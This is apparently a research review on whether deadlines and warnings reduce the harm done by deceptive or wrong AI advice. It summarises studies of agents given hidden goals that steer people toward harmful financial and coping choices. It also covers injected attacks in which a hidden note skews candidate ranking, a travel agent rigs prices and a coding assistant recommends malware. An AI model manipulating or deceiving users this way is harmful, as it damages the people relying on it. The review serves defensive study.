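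Rieger and colleagues found that people were right on 83.7% of images with the shorter deadline and 90.4% with the longer one. Their sensitivity, on a measure similar to d′, was 1.96 and 2.81 respectively. The study found no change in the gap between aided and unaided performance, which would be expected to change if haste had made people more dependent on the aid.

The participants had little reason to depend on the aid, since they were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it. In each block of 60 images, the aid gave eight false alarms and missed only one weapon. The shorter deadline made people lean towards "no weapon", perhaps partly because running out of time counted as that answer. This would have given them some protection against the false alarms. An adversary trying to get a weapon through would also push people towards "no weapon", but this experiment hardly tested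 that case.

Older experiments with better aids had a different outcome. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes 2009 work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to follow it and did at least as well as the aid. Rieger and colleagues point out that these experiments used much tighter deadlines, which may have forced people to depend on the aid.

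Rieger and Manzey used a simulated medical search task in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*. According to the summary in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), time pressure harmed unaided performance, a highly reliable aid reduced the harm, and hurried people with the aid searched less of the image. Someone who has stopped searching has little evidence to weigh against a false cue. But an aid that is nearly always right gives very few false cues, so such experiments mainly show that people follow good advice.

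Time pressure may also weaken people's resistance to an AI they have reason to doubt. In *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis by Van Rossum (2025), 74 people judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from either a human or an AI. When they had enough time, people tended to go against an AI that was right only 60% of the time, even though it was right more often than not. Time pressure reduced this tendency, but it did not make people rely more on an AI that was right 80% of the time. An adversary that people already distrust could therefore gain more from a deadline than one they still trust. The published summary reports the effect as a bias towards or away from the advice, which is not the same as the accuracy people lose when advice is wrong.

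Salatino and colleagues tested the shortest deadline in a military setting, 4 seconds. They asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play drone pilots and decide whether to attack, with 4 or 15 seconds per decision and with or without an AI's recommendation. The scenario is the only factor they report as affecting how often people attacked. People attacked 95.8% of the time when an attack was clearly justified and 1.8% of the time when it clearly was not, which left little room for the AI or the deadline to have an effect. They attacked about 60% of the time in the moral dilemmas, but those had no agreed right answer. The analysis also does not separate good recommendations from bad ones, so it does not show that the shorter deadline led to more errors or that it made bad recommendations reduce accuracy more.

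People felt slightly less responsible under the short deadline, with an average rating of 70.8 compared with 73.3 on a scale from −100 to 100. Salatino and colleagues connect this with overreliance on the AI, but people can feel less responsible for a decision simply because they had no time to think about it.

### Less time to look

People who decide quickly usually also have less time to examine the evidence, but an experiment can separate the two. Hua and colleagues showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds. The faces then disappeared, and participants could take as long as they liked to say whether the photos showed the same person. Next, they saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and answered again. The researchers call this time pressure, but the limit applied only to viewing the faces.

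When people saw the faces for 2 seconds, their first answers were right about 63% of the time, compared with 68% after 10 seconds. Their final answers were right 77.6% and 79.8% of the time, so the system improved accuracy more after the shorter viewing. People also changed their answers more often after 2 seconds (17.7% of trials) than after 10 (14.8%), but they had made more mistakes and so disagreed with the system more often. A rough calculation from the reported accuracies suggests that they gave way in about half of disagreements after either viewing time, and so did not rely on the system more when they had seen the faces only briefly.

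When the system was wrong, people gave up a correct answer in 138 of 774 trials, an average drop in accuracy of about 18 percentage points. Hua and colleagues had predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors after a shorter look. Overall accuracy on these trials was lower when the viewing time was short, but the drop caused by the system was not significantly larger.

The drop was 44% of first-answer accuracy after 2 seconds, 45% after 5 and 31% after 10. This share corresponds to *s* in the formula above. With less viewing time, *s* may have risen while *p* fell, so that the drop in points barely changed. Each participant saw only two false cues per viewing time, so the experiment cannot rule out a larger drop in points either.

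The participants' confidence ratings give some support to the idea that people rely more on an AI when they have little evidence of their own. They switched to the system's wrong verdict on 33% of trials when their first answer was a guess, but on only 7% when they had answered "definitely". However, the pattern of confidence ratings was similar at all three viewing times, which suggests that people did not fully notice how much less information they had at the shorter ones.

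Confidence also stayed almost the same in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples. Across 560 assessments, their confidence averaged 3.65 out of 5 without time pressure and 3.63 with it. Their reliance on the AI's advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (full agreement). These reliance averages combine good and bad advice, so the rise could have helped as many decisions as it harmed.

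### Less time to consider the advice

Time pressure has a different effect when it comes after the advice appears. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, separated the time people had to look at a problem from the time they had to reconsider their answer after an AI's suggestion. People were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to reconsider. The effect of the time they had to look at the problem depended on the task.

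This supports the second prediction. People who had just committed to an answer needed time to change it, and a short deadline made them more likely to keep it. The finding concerns following the AI in general and does not show whether false cues reduced accuracy less under the short deadline. All else equal, they should have, because people who ignore the advice cannot be misled by it.

An aid that takes a long time to use loses most of its influence when people are in a hurry. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* reports an experiment in which people answered clinical questions first on their own, with no time limit, and then with a medical literature search tool, which was not an AI adviser. The tool raised the share of correct answers from 36.1% to 64.7% under low time pressure, but only from 30.7% to 41.0% under high time pressure. People in a hurry do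 want help. In a missile-planning task, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues found that people used the automation more often when time was short. But they can only use help they have time to take in, and a coloured circle takes far less time to read than a page of search results.

This may be why the order of advice matters. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, the clocks significantly increased agreement with bad advice when the advice came first, but only marginally when it came after an answer. Late cues also misled people less than early ones in the second drone study, though the late cues came from a more accurate AI.

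### Stakes and workload

Experiments often tie deadlines to money, and people may respond to the money. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested the two pressures separately. They asked 302 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which was wrong for half of the reviews. In the baseline condition, each correct answer earned 50 cents. In the payment condition, each wrong answer also cost 80 cents. In the timed condition, a correct answer earned the 50 cents only if it came within 30 seconds.

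One group saw the AI's verdict alone, another saw the words that had influenced it, and a third read a short explanation written by ChatGPT. The researchers told ChatGPT which verdict to defend, so it argued for that verdict whether it was true or false.

The threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first answer than in the baseline condition and 10% longer to consider the advice. The timer cut the time per review from about 30 seconds to 20. In the group with ChatGPT's explanations, both kinds of pressure made people significantly less likely to keep a correct answer when the AI was wrong, so the extra time people took when they could lose money did not protect them.

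The result for the timed condition is the best evidence in these experiments that time pressure increases the harm done by false advice, because the measure starts from people's own first answers. The evidence was weaker in the other two groups. The timed result also does not quite fit the first prediction, because the timer made people with ChatGPT's explanations less likely to accept the AI's advice when the AI was right and they were wrong. If they had simply relied on the AI more, they would have accepted more good advice as well as more bad.

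Haduong and Smith nevertheless conclude that stress made people rely more on the AI, and one participant reported just going along with it when timed. But the numbers fit better with people becoming worse at telling good explanations from bad ones. In earlier research, people judging these reviews on their own were right only 55% of the time, so the participants had little besides the explanation to judge by.

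Workload depends on how much a person has to handle at once. A deadline raises it, but so does a second task or a dim screen. In the drone studies, Baker and colleagues raised workload by dimming the scene, without changing the time limit. Tatasciore and Loft say time pressure can increase perceived workload as well as affect how accurately people use an aid. None of the deadline experiments described here varied workload independently of time, so some of the apparent effects of haste may come from overload.

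### Fraud under time pressure

Two experiments on fraud may suggest that haste makes people easier to deceive, but neither involved an AI agent. In both, the researchers set the time limit, whereas a real fraudster would convey urgency in the message.

Lyu, Gao and Zhang (2025), in *The impact of time pressure and type of fraud on susceptibility*, had 170 people judge whether 16 online scenarios were legitimate or fraudulent. Half had no time limit. The other half had roughly the average time the first group took on each scenario, which was 40 seconds for the first scenario. Sensitivity (d′) was 1.70 under time pressure and 2.49 without it.

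The gap between 1.70 under time pressure and 2.49 without it is large, but both figures appear to be sums across two types of scam. Lyu and colleagues also report an average d′ of 0.88 for scams that threatened a loss and 1.22 for scams that promised a gain. These add up to 2.10, which is the average of 1.70 and 2.49. The d′ for a single type of scam was therefore probably about 0.85 under time pressure and 1.25 without it. An unbiased person with those scores would get roughly 66% and 73% of judgements right. Time pressure had a significant effect only for scams that threatened a loss. Each person judged just four fraudulent and four legitimate scenarios of each type, so the individual scores are also very coarse.

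The effect was smaller in an earlier study by Jones, Towse and colleagues (2019), *Email fraud*. They asked 224 students and staff to judge 36 emails, half of them phishing attempts. Some had five minutes for the whole set, about 8 seconds per email. The rest worked at their own pace and usually took 10 to 15 minutes. The average d′ was 1.00 under time pressure and 1.19 without it, which corresponds to about 69% and 72% correct for an unbiased person. Time pressure explained about 3% of the variation between people.

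Both experiments show that hurried people are worse at telling fraudulent messages from genuine ones. Neither can show that a false cue lowers accuracy more under time pressure, because people were judging the deceptive message itself, so there was no measure of their accuracy without it. An ordinary speed-accuracy trade-off could explain both results.

### When haste helps an adversary

The first prediction holds best when the advice comes first, can be understood at a glance, and concerns a question people don't have time to answer themselves. The puzzles with early advice and Rice and Keller's work with reliable aids both fit this description. The second prediction holds when people have already committed to an answer and the deadline leaves them less time to reconsider it. When people can do the task about as well as the aid and the deadline is only moderately tight, as in the luggage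 experiment, errors rise with and without advice, but reliance hardly changes.

Fan and colleagues are therefore right that haste can help attackers, but in fewer situations than they suggest. The two clearest signs that time pressure makes bad advice more harmful come from the alien puzzles and the hotel reviews, where people took 20 seconds or more per decision. No experiment here with a deadline of 5 seconds or less shows that time pressure increases the harm from misleading cues. This is only weak evidence against such an effect, since these experiments either used few misleading cues or did not analyze them separately.

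An adversary may benefit from a deadline even if false cues lower accuracy no more than they would without one. In the luggage experiment, the shorter time limit alone lowered accuracy by almost 7 points. If a false cue lowers accuracy by the same amount with or without a deadline, people who face both still make the most mistakes. An adversary that controls the interface can also create conditions that favour it, by showing people a short answer before they have formed their own.

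## Does knowing that an AI may deceive reduce its influence?

An adversary gains nothing from people who know that its answer is false and ignore it, even if it controls the interface. Researchers have mostly tested whether knowing that an AI may deceive protects people on decisions that take minutes, so participants had time to use what they knew. Warnings raise further problems under a deadline, but the results are mixed even without one. Some warnings halved the number of errors, and others had no detectable effect.

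### Agents with a hidden goal and no warning

Participants in the study by Sabour and colleagues did not know that the agents had hidden objectives. In each scenario, they rated four options, one good and three harmful, then talked to an agent and rated the options again. In the financial scenarios, the harmful options included excessive or nonexistent products. In the emotional scenarios, they were poor ways of coping, such as self-blame.

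After talking to an agent that had a hidden goal but no special training in manipulation, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of financial cases and 42.3% of emotional ones. With the neutral agent, the rates were 28.3% and 12.8%. (The preprint's abstract gives 35.8% instead of 28.3%.) Adding a list of psychological tactics to the hidden-goal agent's instructions barely changed how often people switched.

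A later version of the paper gives odds ratios of roughly 5 to 8 for preferring the inferior option. These are larger than the corresponding ratios of percentages, because odds are the number of cases in which something happens divided by the number in which it does not. For example, a rise from 12.8% to 42.3% makes the harmful choice 3.3 times as common but gives an odds ratio of 5.0. The comparison also has no group without an AI. The neutral agent helped people, who switched to the best option in 31.7% of financial cases, so the gap between the agents combines the harm of bad advice with the benefit of good advice. Sabour and colleagues call their findings preliminary because the decisions were hypothetical and little was at stake.

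Most participants showed no sign of noticing the manipulation. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% of those who talked to the simpler manipulative agent and 78.9% of those who talked to the one that used tactics called it helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral agent. Nobody asked participants whether the agent had ulterior motives, but 13.2% of those with the simpler agent and 28.9% of those with the one that used tactics raised the possibility themselves. Although more people voiced suspicion of the second agent, the two did about equal harm. Either suspicion protected few of the people who felt it, or the tactics swayed enough of the others to offset that protection.

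### Warnings that an AI can be wrong

The mildest warning discloses only that an AI was involved. PsyPost's *Slapping an AI generated label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing them* describes an experiment in which 92% of participants believed the label naming the author of a policy message, but the label had no effect on how much the message persuaded them. Participants had little reason to discount an argument just because a machine wrote it, so this result doesn't show that the label failed.

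A warning about errors gives people a better reason to hold back from following an AI. The most careful tests of such warnings are in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (Vicente and Matute, 2026). Vicente and Matute had already found, in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), that people copied an AI's conspicuous mistakes and kept making them after the AI was gone. In the 2026 tests, they tried to prevent this with a warning of a sentence or two at the start.

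Participants played doctors diagnosing a fictional disease from pictures of tissue by judging whether more of the cells were dark or light. They had no deadline, and had to pass a practice test first. The AI's verdict appeared above each of 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, always those with one particular mixture, such as 40% dark cells and 60% light. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

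In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third got no figure. The other two experiments had 198 and 243 participants, recruited online. Everyone read that AI recommendations can help reduce human error. The warned groups also read that AI systems are not infallible and that "they can also be biased and make erroneous recommendations."

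| Experiment and warning | False advice, no warning | False advice, warned | AI removed, no warning | AI removed, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 29% | 13% | 19% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 29% | 20% | 19% | 13% |
| 2: general warning | 29.5% | 17% | 27.5% | 13.5% |
| 3: general warning | 35% | 32% | 24% | 15% |

*Error rates on the kind of picture that the AI always got wrong, from Vicente and Matute. The figures for the second experiment average two versions of the task.*

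In the first two experiments, a short warning prevented around half of the errors. Vicente and Matute conclude from the first that it is better to stress the AI's errors than its accuracy. The results fit this conclusion, but the difference between the two groups given a figure was not significant. The "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the group given no figure only in the second half of the trials with AI, after the latter had begun to follow the AI more. Vicente and Matute also cite work by Kim and Song in which both ways of presenting the figure made people less likely to accept an AI's recommendations, with no difference between the two.

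The third experiment used the same warning as the second, but the warning had almost no effect while the AI was on. Unlike the other experiments, it included a group that worked without the AI throughout, and this group made errors on only 4% of the critical pictures. Compared with that group, false cues raised the error rate by about 31 percentage points without the warning and 28 with it. The fairest estimate for the general warning probably combines the second and third experiments, which gives a drop in errors of about 8 percentage points.

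It is not obvious why the same words worked once and not again. One clue is what people already knew. In the second experiment, 93% of warned participants and 82% of unwarned ones said afterwards that they had noticed mistakes by the AI. In the third, the figures were 85% and 81%, so the warning seems to have added little to what people found out for themselves. (The clue is a weak one, because people who resist an AI for any reason will also notice more of its mistakes.)

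A person can know fairly accurately how often an AI is wrong and still not recognise when it is wrong. In the first experiment, the students who were not told an error rate made the most errors, even though they estimated the AI's error rate more accurately afterwards than both informed groups did. Their estimate was 22.3%, and the true rate was 16.7%.

Vicente and Matute put more weight on the errors people made after the AI was removed. In that phase of the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning made significantly more errors than people who had never used it, while warned people did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, which is the comparison that would show an effect of the warning. The second experiment gives better support for such an effect, since warned people made fewer errors across both phases.

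### A warning with nothing to check

A person warned that an AI may deceive can recheck a picture of cells, but has no similar way to check the influence of a biased writing assistant. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024), 2,582 people wrote about contested questions while an AI suggested how to continue their sentences. The researchers had biased the suggestions towards one side. In a survey afterwards, participants' attitudes had moved towards that side, and most were unaware of the bias.

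*Science Advances* published a study of biased AI autocomplete in March 2026. *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*, on the news site Particle.news, puts the shift at roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. The Transmitter reports that it made no difference whether the researchers warned people beforehand or debriefed them afterwards, and that most people described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced."

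The researchers say attitudes shifted because people had, in effect, written the biased views themselves. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* supports this explanation, reporting that the suggestions moved opinion more than ready-made arguments did. But Particle.news reports evidence against it: attitudes shifted even among people who did not accept the suggested text. Reading and considering a suggestion may be enough to shift attitudes.

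There is no correct attitude to the death penalty, so the shift is not a false-cue cost, and a person who changes their mind after reading a decent argument has not necessarily made a mistake. This may also be why the warning failed. People had been warned that the AI might be biased, but they found its suggestions reasonable and so saw none that the warning applied to.

### Agents turned against their users

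In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), people could often have detected the deception, but they were busy. The researchers built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab, in which 303 people worked with AI agents on realistic tasks. Each person did three of nine tasks, and in every task an attacker had tampered with the agent or its materials. For example, a hidden note in a job application skewed the agent's ranking of candidates, an AI travel agent inflated the price of one option to push a preferred vendor, and a programming assistant recommended malicious software.

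All participants received one of three warnings. One group saw a single disclaimer at the start. Another saw a small icon and a warning beside each of the agent's replies. The third saw a dialog box when the agent's output was suspicious and had to acknowledge it before going on. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as perceiving the attack. By this lenient standard, 8.6% of people perceived the attack with the disclaimer, 20.0% with the warning beside each reply and 25.0% with the dialog box. Fewer could describe what had gone wrong (2.7% with the disclaimer and 17.2% with the dialog box).

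Li and colleagues present the 8.6% as a share of participants, but they also count 85 of their 303 participants (28%) as having perceived an attack. These figures are consistent only if the lower rates refer to single tasks. The 8.6% therefore probably means that people who saw only the disclaimer noticed about one attack in twelve.

The study had no unwarned group, so it cannot show what effect the disclaimer had. The effect was probably very small, since only 24% of the people who got the disclaimer confirmed having seen it. The 8.6% therefore mostly reflects people who were unaware of any warning, and does not show that informed people are helpless. The higher rate with the alert may overstate how much the alert helped, because a box that interrupts the work with a warning also gives people something to mention when a researcher asks whether they noticed anything unusual. The rise in correct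 descriptions is better evidence that the alert helped.

The alert had the largest effect where people could easily check the agent's work. On a cover letter, the share of people who noticed something rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert, and on a web search from 9.8% to 50%. On travel bookings it rose only from 7.9% to 15%, and on emails from 9.3% to 15%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the effort of checking, since a reader can see at a glance that a letter is poor but has to compare prices and schedules to catch a rigged itinerary. The explanation is plausible, but the samples are small. The text describes three groups of about 100 people, while the results tables list 183 people with the disclaimer and 60 in each of the other two groups. If the tables are right, about 20 people did each task with the alert, and those who noticed something numbered about eight on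 the cover letter, ten on the web search, and three each on travel bookings and emails.

Li and colleagues also report a gap between awareness and action. Participants rated the medical task as the most dangerous, at 4.33 out of 5 for severity, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it. However, people can know that a wrong diagnosis is serious without noticing that somebody has altered a patient's questionnaire. The study measured whether people noticed attacks. To show a gap between awareness and action, it would have to find people who noticed an attack and followed the agent anyway.

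People who felt confident that they could identify problems with AI were no better than the rest at noticing the attacks (8.0% against 8.9%). Those who had seen an AI fail, or thought they might have, noticed them more often than those who had not (9.5% against 5.0%). The warnings also reassured some people. Among participants who missed the attacks, trust in the agents often rose more with the reminders and alerts than with the disclaimer. One of them said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety."

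### Knowing that this particular video is fake

In principle, knowing that a specific cue is false should protect a person from it. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested this with videos they had made themselves, so nobody could have seen them before. In two of their three experiments, a fictional local official seemed to admit on hidden camera to taking a bribe. In the other, a vegan influencer confessed to having been seen eating meat.

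Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video," with an explanation of the term. Everyone then rated the person's guilt from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint was "impossible to say," the appropriate answer for someone with no evidence. A control group saw the bribery video with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

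In the first experiment, the average rating was −0.40 in the control group and 0.87 among people who had read the warning. The second experiment added a general warning that deepfakes exist, and a real version of the video with an actor.

| | No warning | General warning | "This video is a deepfake" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

*Share of people who thought the official guilty and gave the video as a reason, in the second experiment by Clark and Lewandowsky. In the control group it was 10.4%.*

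With the control group as the baseline, the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's influence on this measure and about 63% of its influence on the average guilt rating. The warning therefore helped considerably, but much of the deepfake's influence remained.

Some of the video's remaining influence could have come from people who did not believe the warning, so Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at those who said that the video was fake. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 warned participants said so, and 28 of them (54%) still relied on the video to conclude that the official was guilty. Of the 23 who were not convinced, 12 (52%) relied on it. Accepting the warning seems to have made no difference, though the groups are small, and in the third experiment those who accepted it relied on the video less often than those who did not (50% against 65%).

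Clark and Lewandowsky warn that the framing of the task may explain part of this. Participants judged a fictional man based on a fake video within a fictional story. Some may have treated the confession as part of the plot, and therefore as evidence of his guilt, even if they believed the video was fake. The researchers found no sign of this in the participants' written explanations, but they do not rule it out.

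The attention check could also have inflated the result. To pass, people who saw the deepfake had to know where the official said he had hidden the money, so anyone who stopped listening after reading the warning would have failed. The check excluded 29 people from the first experiment, which ended with 75 in the warned group and 100 in the control group. Some of those excluded may have been the people the warning protected best.

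*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports the same partial effect in two experiments with 1,250 people each. The deepfake showed a witness on a podcast naming a politician as the driver in a hit-and-run accident. Warned participants thought the politician less guilty than unwarned participants did, but guiltier than did people who had only read about the accident. In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness sought publicity and had convictions for fraud. Even combined with the warning, this information removed only about half of the video's effect. With samples this large, chance is very unlikely to explain the results. But the politician was again fictional, so the question of framing remains, and the warning said only that the content was "likely to be false," which left some room for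 believing it.

A fake may influence people even when they detect it themselves. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* describes an experiment in the United States and the Netherlands in which viewers found doctored videos of politicians far less believable than genuine ones, but the videos still damaged the politicians' reputations. If these results are averages, though, the damage could come mainly from the minority of viewers who believed the videos.

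### Specificity, timing and the chance to check

In Clark and Lewandowsky's second experiment, a warning about a particular cue was much better than a warning about AI in general at convincing people that the deepfake was fake. The average rating on the seven-point scale was 1.88 with the specific warning and 0.18 with the general one. Guilt ratings did not differ significantly (0.62 and 0.73, respectively), though with fewer than 40 people per group on average, the experiment could have missed a moderate advantage for the specific warning. Still, guilt ratings clearly did not depend only on whether people thought the video was fake, because the general warning lowered them without making people more likely to call it fake.

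The evidence on timing is harder to interpret because the studies rarely varied timing alone. In two of Vicente and Matute's experiments, a one-sentence warning before 60 pictures was enough to reduce the AI's influence, but participants read it in the instructions for a short, simple task. Li and colleagues found that a single disclaimer before 40 minutes of office work was not enough, but most participants did not register it. The alert that interrupted the work also came at the right moment and pointed to a particular output, so its advantage could come from the interruption, the timing or the information. Warnings about the writing assistant did not reduce its influence, whether they came before or after.

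Whether people could check the facts explains more of the pattern. Warnings cut errors most clearly when people had the evidence in front of them and could judge it themselves, as with the cells. In HAT-Lab, the alert helped more with the cover letter than with the itinerary. People who watched the official's confession had no evidence to compare it with, and those who wrote about the death penalty had no fact to look up. Vicente and Matute's third experiment is an exception. The evidence was on the screen, and people without the AI read it correctly 96% of the time, but warned participants still gave the AI's wrong answer on almost a third of the critical pictures. They may not have checked the evidence, or they may have checked it and followed the AI anyway.

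Previous research does not easily resolve the disagreement. Vicente and Matute cite an experiment by Vered and colleagues in which people followed an AI's wrong recommendations even after learning about its limitations and their ability to overrule it. Vicente and Matute acknowledge that they cannot say which feature of a task makes a warning work.

### Do warned people also reject good advice?

A warning that makes people distrust every cue will reduce the errors they make by following false cues, but it will add errors from rejecting true ones. In signal detection terms, it shifts the criterion (how readily people accept a cue) without changing sensitivity (how well they distinguish true cues from false ones). An experiment needs both true and false cues to separate these two effects.

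This problem did not appear in Vicente and Matute's experiments, where warned and unwarned people made almost equally few errors on pictures the AI got right. In the first experiment, for example, the error rates on the hardest of these pictures were 7% with the "20% wrong" message and 5% without a figure. But the task was easy enough that people who ignored good advice would usually have reached the same answer alone. The experiments therefore do not show whether a warning would do harm when people need the AI more, such as when it helps a radiologist by detecting things the radiologist cannot see.

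Clark and Lewandowsky's general warning about deepfakes also significantly lowered guilt ratings for the real video, from 2.18 to 1.49, although that video was good evidence within the story. The share of people who relied on the real video fell by about 8 percentage points, compared with 24 for the deepfake, so the warning may have helped people tell the two apart. However, the test for such a difference in the guilt ratings was not significant, and Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings altogether because they may spread distrust. Spearing and colleagues similarly found that warned participants had less trust in the voiceover that introduced the witness.

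In HAT-Lab, reminders and alerts raised the share of attacks that people noticed. This does not settle the question, because every task contained an attack, so the study could not measure how often the same people would have suspected an honest agent.

Warnings can also be false. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the real video was a deepfake, the share who relied on it dropped from 89.7% to 65.8%. An adversary that controls both the warnings and the cues could therefore exploit people's caution by flagging true information.

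## Does a warning still help when there is little time to use it?

Most of the people whom warnings protected from an AI's errors had unlimited time to recheck the evidence. Someone with two seconds may remember the warning but have no time to act on it. But a warning may also make people less willing to trust what the AI says before they face a decision. If so, a deadline should not weaken its effect much.

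To answer this question, an experiment would have to vary both what people know about an adversarial AI agent and how long they have to answer. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest experiments vary only one of these factors, replace the AI with written statements, or replace the deadline with a distracting task.

### What the missing experiment would have to show

Suppose that an experimenter measured the false-cue cost in four groups and got these invented results:

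| | No warning | Warning | Benefit of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 30 points | 15 points | 15 points |
| Deadline | 30 points | 30 points | 0 points |

The claim that awareness fails under speed pressure refers to the last column, where the warning saves people 15 points when they have time and none when they don't. Statisticians call this difference between two differences an interaction.

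The averages for each factor, known as main effects, would not show this. Averaged over both time conditions, false cues lower performance by 30 points in unwarned people and 22.5 in warned people, so the warning seems to work. Averaged over both warning conditions, the drop is 22.5 points without a deadline and 30 with one, so deadlines seem to do harm. But the averages would be the same if the drops were 26.25 points (unwarned) and 18.75 (warned) without a deadline, and 33.75 and 26.25 with one. The warning would then reduce the drop by 7.5 points with or without a deadline.

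The interaction between warning and deadline is in one way easier to measure than the accuracy lost to false cues. If the warning affects only how people treat the AI, warned and unwarned people with the same deadline have the same unaided accuracy, which cancels out when one group's loss is subtracted from the other's. The experimenter therefore needs only each group's accuracy on false-cue trials.

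However, a small interaction between the warning and the deadline would prove little. A warning might halve the share of trials on which people copy the AI, from 37.5% to 18.75%, both with and without a deadline. If unaided accuracy is 80% without the deadline and 70% with it, the warning would raise accuracy by 15 percentage points without the deadline and about 13 with it, even though it reduced copying equally in both conditions.

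The experiment would also need a lot of people. If 100 per group are enough to detect the 15-point benefit without a deadline, it takes about 200 in each of the four groups to detect with equal reliability that a deadline abolishes it, because the noise in all four averages adds up. If the deadline only halves the benefit, it takes about 800 in each. (This assumes that each person serves in one group. Testing the same people with and without a deadline would need fewer.)

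Existing experiments with AI aids fill in parts of the table. Vicente and Matute compared warned and unwarned people who had no deadline. Baker and colleagues gave all their drone operators the same mild warning and the same deadline, so their study fills only one cell. Hua and colleagues varied how long people could look at the faces, but told everyone how accurate the system was. The experiment with patterns resembling QR codes varied time pressure and the quality of the advice, but not whether people were warned about deception. These results can't be combined into one table because the tasks differ too much in difficulty.

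### Readers who knew which statements were false

Much of the case that awareness fails to protect people in a hurry comes from psychology experiments that did not involve AI. *You can't not believe everything you read* (Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone, 1993) reports three of them. In the first, 35 people played trial judges and read two crime reports that crawled across a screen. They knew that black text was true and red text was false. The false statements made one crime look worse and the other look more excusable. Half the readers also had to watch for the digit 5 in a stream of numbers while the false statements went by. Everyone then recommended a prison term of up to 20 years for each criminal.

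Read the Sequences' *Do We Believe Everything We’re Told?* gives the average terms:

| | False statements made the crime worse | False statements excused the crime | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undistracted readers | 7.03 years | 6.03 years | 1.00 year |
| Distracted readers | 11.15 years | 5.83 years | 5.32 years |

Statements that readers knew were false thus made a difference of one year among those who could concentrate and more than five years among those who could not. The second experiment also used distraction. The third used time pressure, and false information affected how much hurried readers liked a college student.

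Distraction added about four years to the prison terms for crimes that the false statements made seem worse, but took only 0.2 years off the others. Perhaps distracted readers were harsher in general, which would have raised both sets of prison terms and hidden a larger drop in the second. Checking this would have required a comparison group that read no false statements.

The experiment has a more serious gap as evidence about warnings, because it had no group that believed the red statements. Every reader knew which statements were false, so the results correspond only to the "warning" column of the invented table. If distraction also makes people rely more on statements they believe, the labels could have reduced the influence of the false statements as much for distracted readers as for the others, even though distracted readers were still more influenced by them.

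These readers also knew far more than most users of an AI aid do. They knew that a particular statement was false, whereas Baker and colleagues' operators knew only that some cues would be false. If haste undermines knowledge that specific, it may well undermine the vaguer kind too, although the two could work in different ways.

### The dispute over automatic belief

Gilbert and his co-authors explained their results with an idea from the philosopher Spinoza, that people cannot understand a statement without at first believing it. On this view, rejecting the statement is a second step that takes effort, and if that step is interrupted, the belief remains. On the rival view, which goes back to Descartes, people first understand a statement and only then accept or reject it. *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims* describes this rival view as one in which a remembered statement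 can carry a "true" tag, a "false" tag or no tag. An interruption should then leave people unsure, and should harm their memory of what was true as much as their memory of what was false.

*Unbelieving the Unbelievable* (Gilbert, Krull and Malone, 1990) had already tested this prediction. People learned supposed facts about the Hopi language, such as "A tica is a fox", each followed by the word "true" or "false". On some trials, they also had to respond immediately to a tone. The interruption barely changed how often people later recalled true statements correctly (55% without it, 58% with it), but it reduced correct recall of false statements from 55% to 35%.

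Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, objected that such statements are unusual, because learning that a tica isn't a fox tells people almost nothing about what a tica is. They showed 20 students faces with statements about each person, marked true or false, and sometimes interrupted them with a tone to classify as high or low. For statements that were uninformative when false, such as "this person drinks tea for breakfast", they got the same result as in 1990. For statements that were informative when false, such as "this person owns a television", the interruption did not affect how well students remembered that the statements were false. People could store "this person is unusual" directly, without storing the statement and marking it as wrong.

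In a second experiment, Hasson and colleagues measured how quickly 16 students recognised a word, such as "optimist", related to a statement they had just read. The students recognised the word faster when they knew the statement was true than when they did not yet know whether it was true. If they had automatically believed every statement, the two times should have been the same.

This objection is directly relevant to AI cues because, when there are only two possible answers, a cue that a person knows to be false is as informative as a true one. The other answer must be right, so an operator who knows that a "target" mark is false can press "non-target". Hasson and colleagues' results suggest that people could retain this knowledge despite an interruption, and perhaps under a deadline. An operator who knows that some marks are false, but not which ones, cannot work out the answer this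 way.

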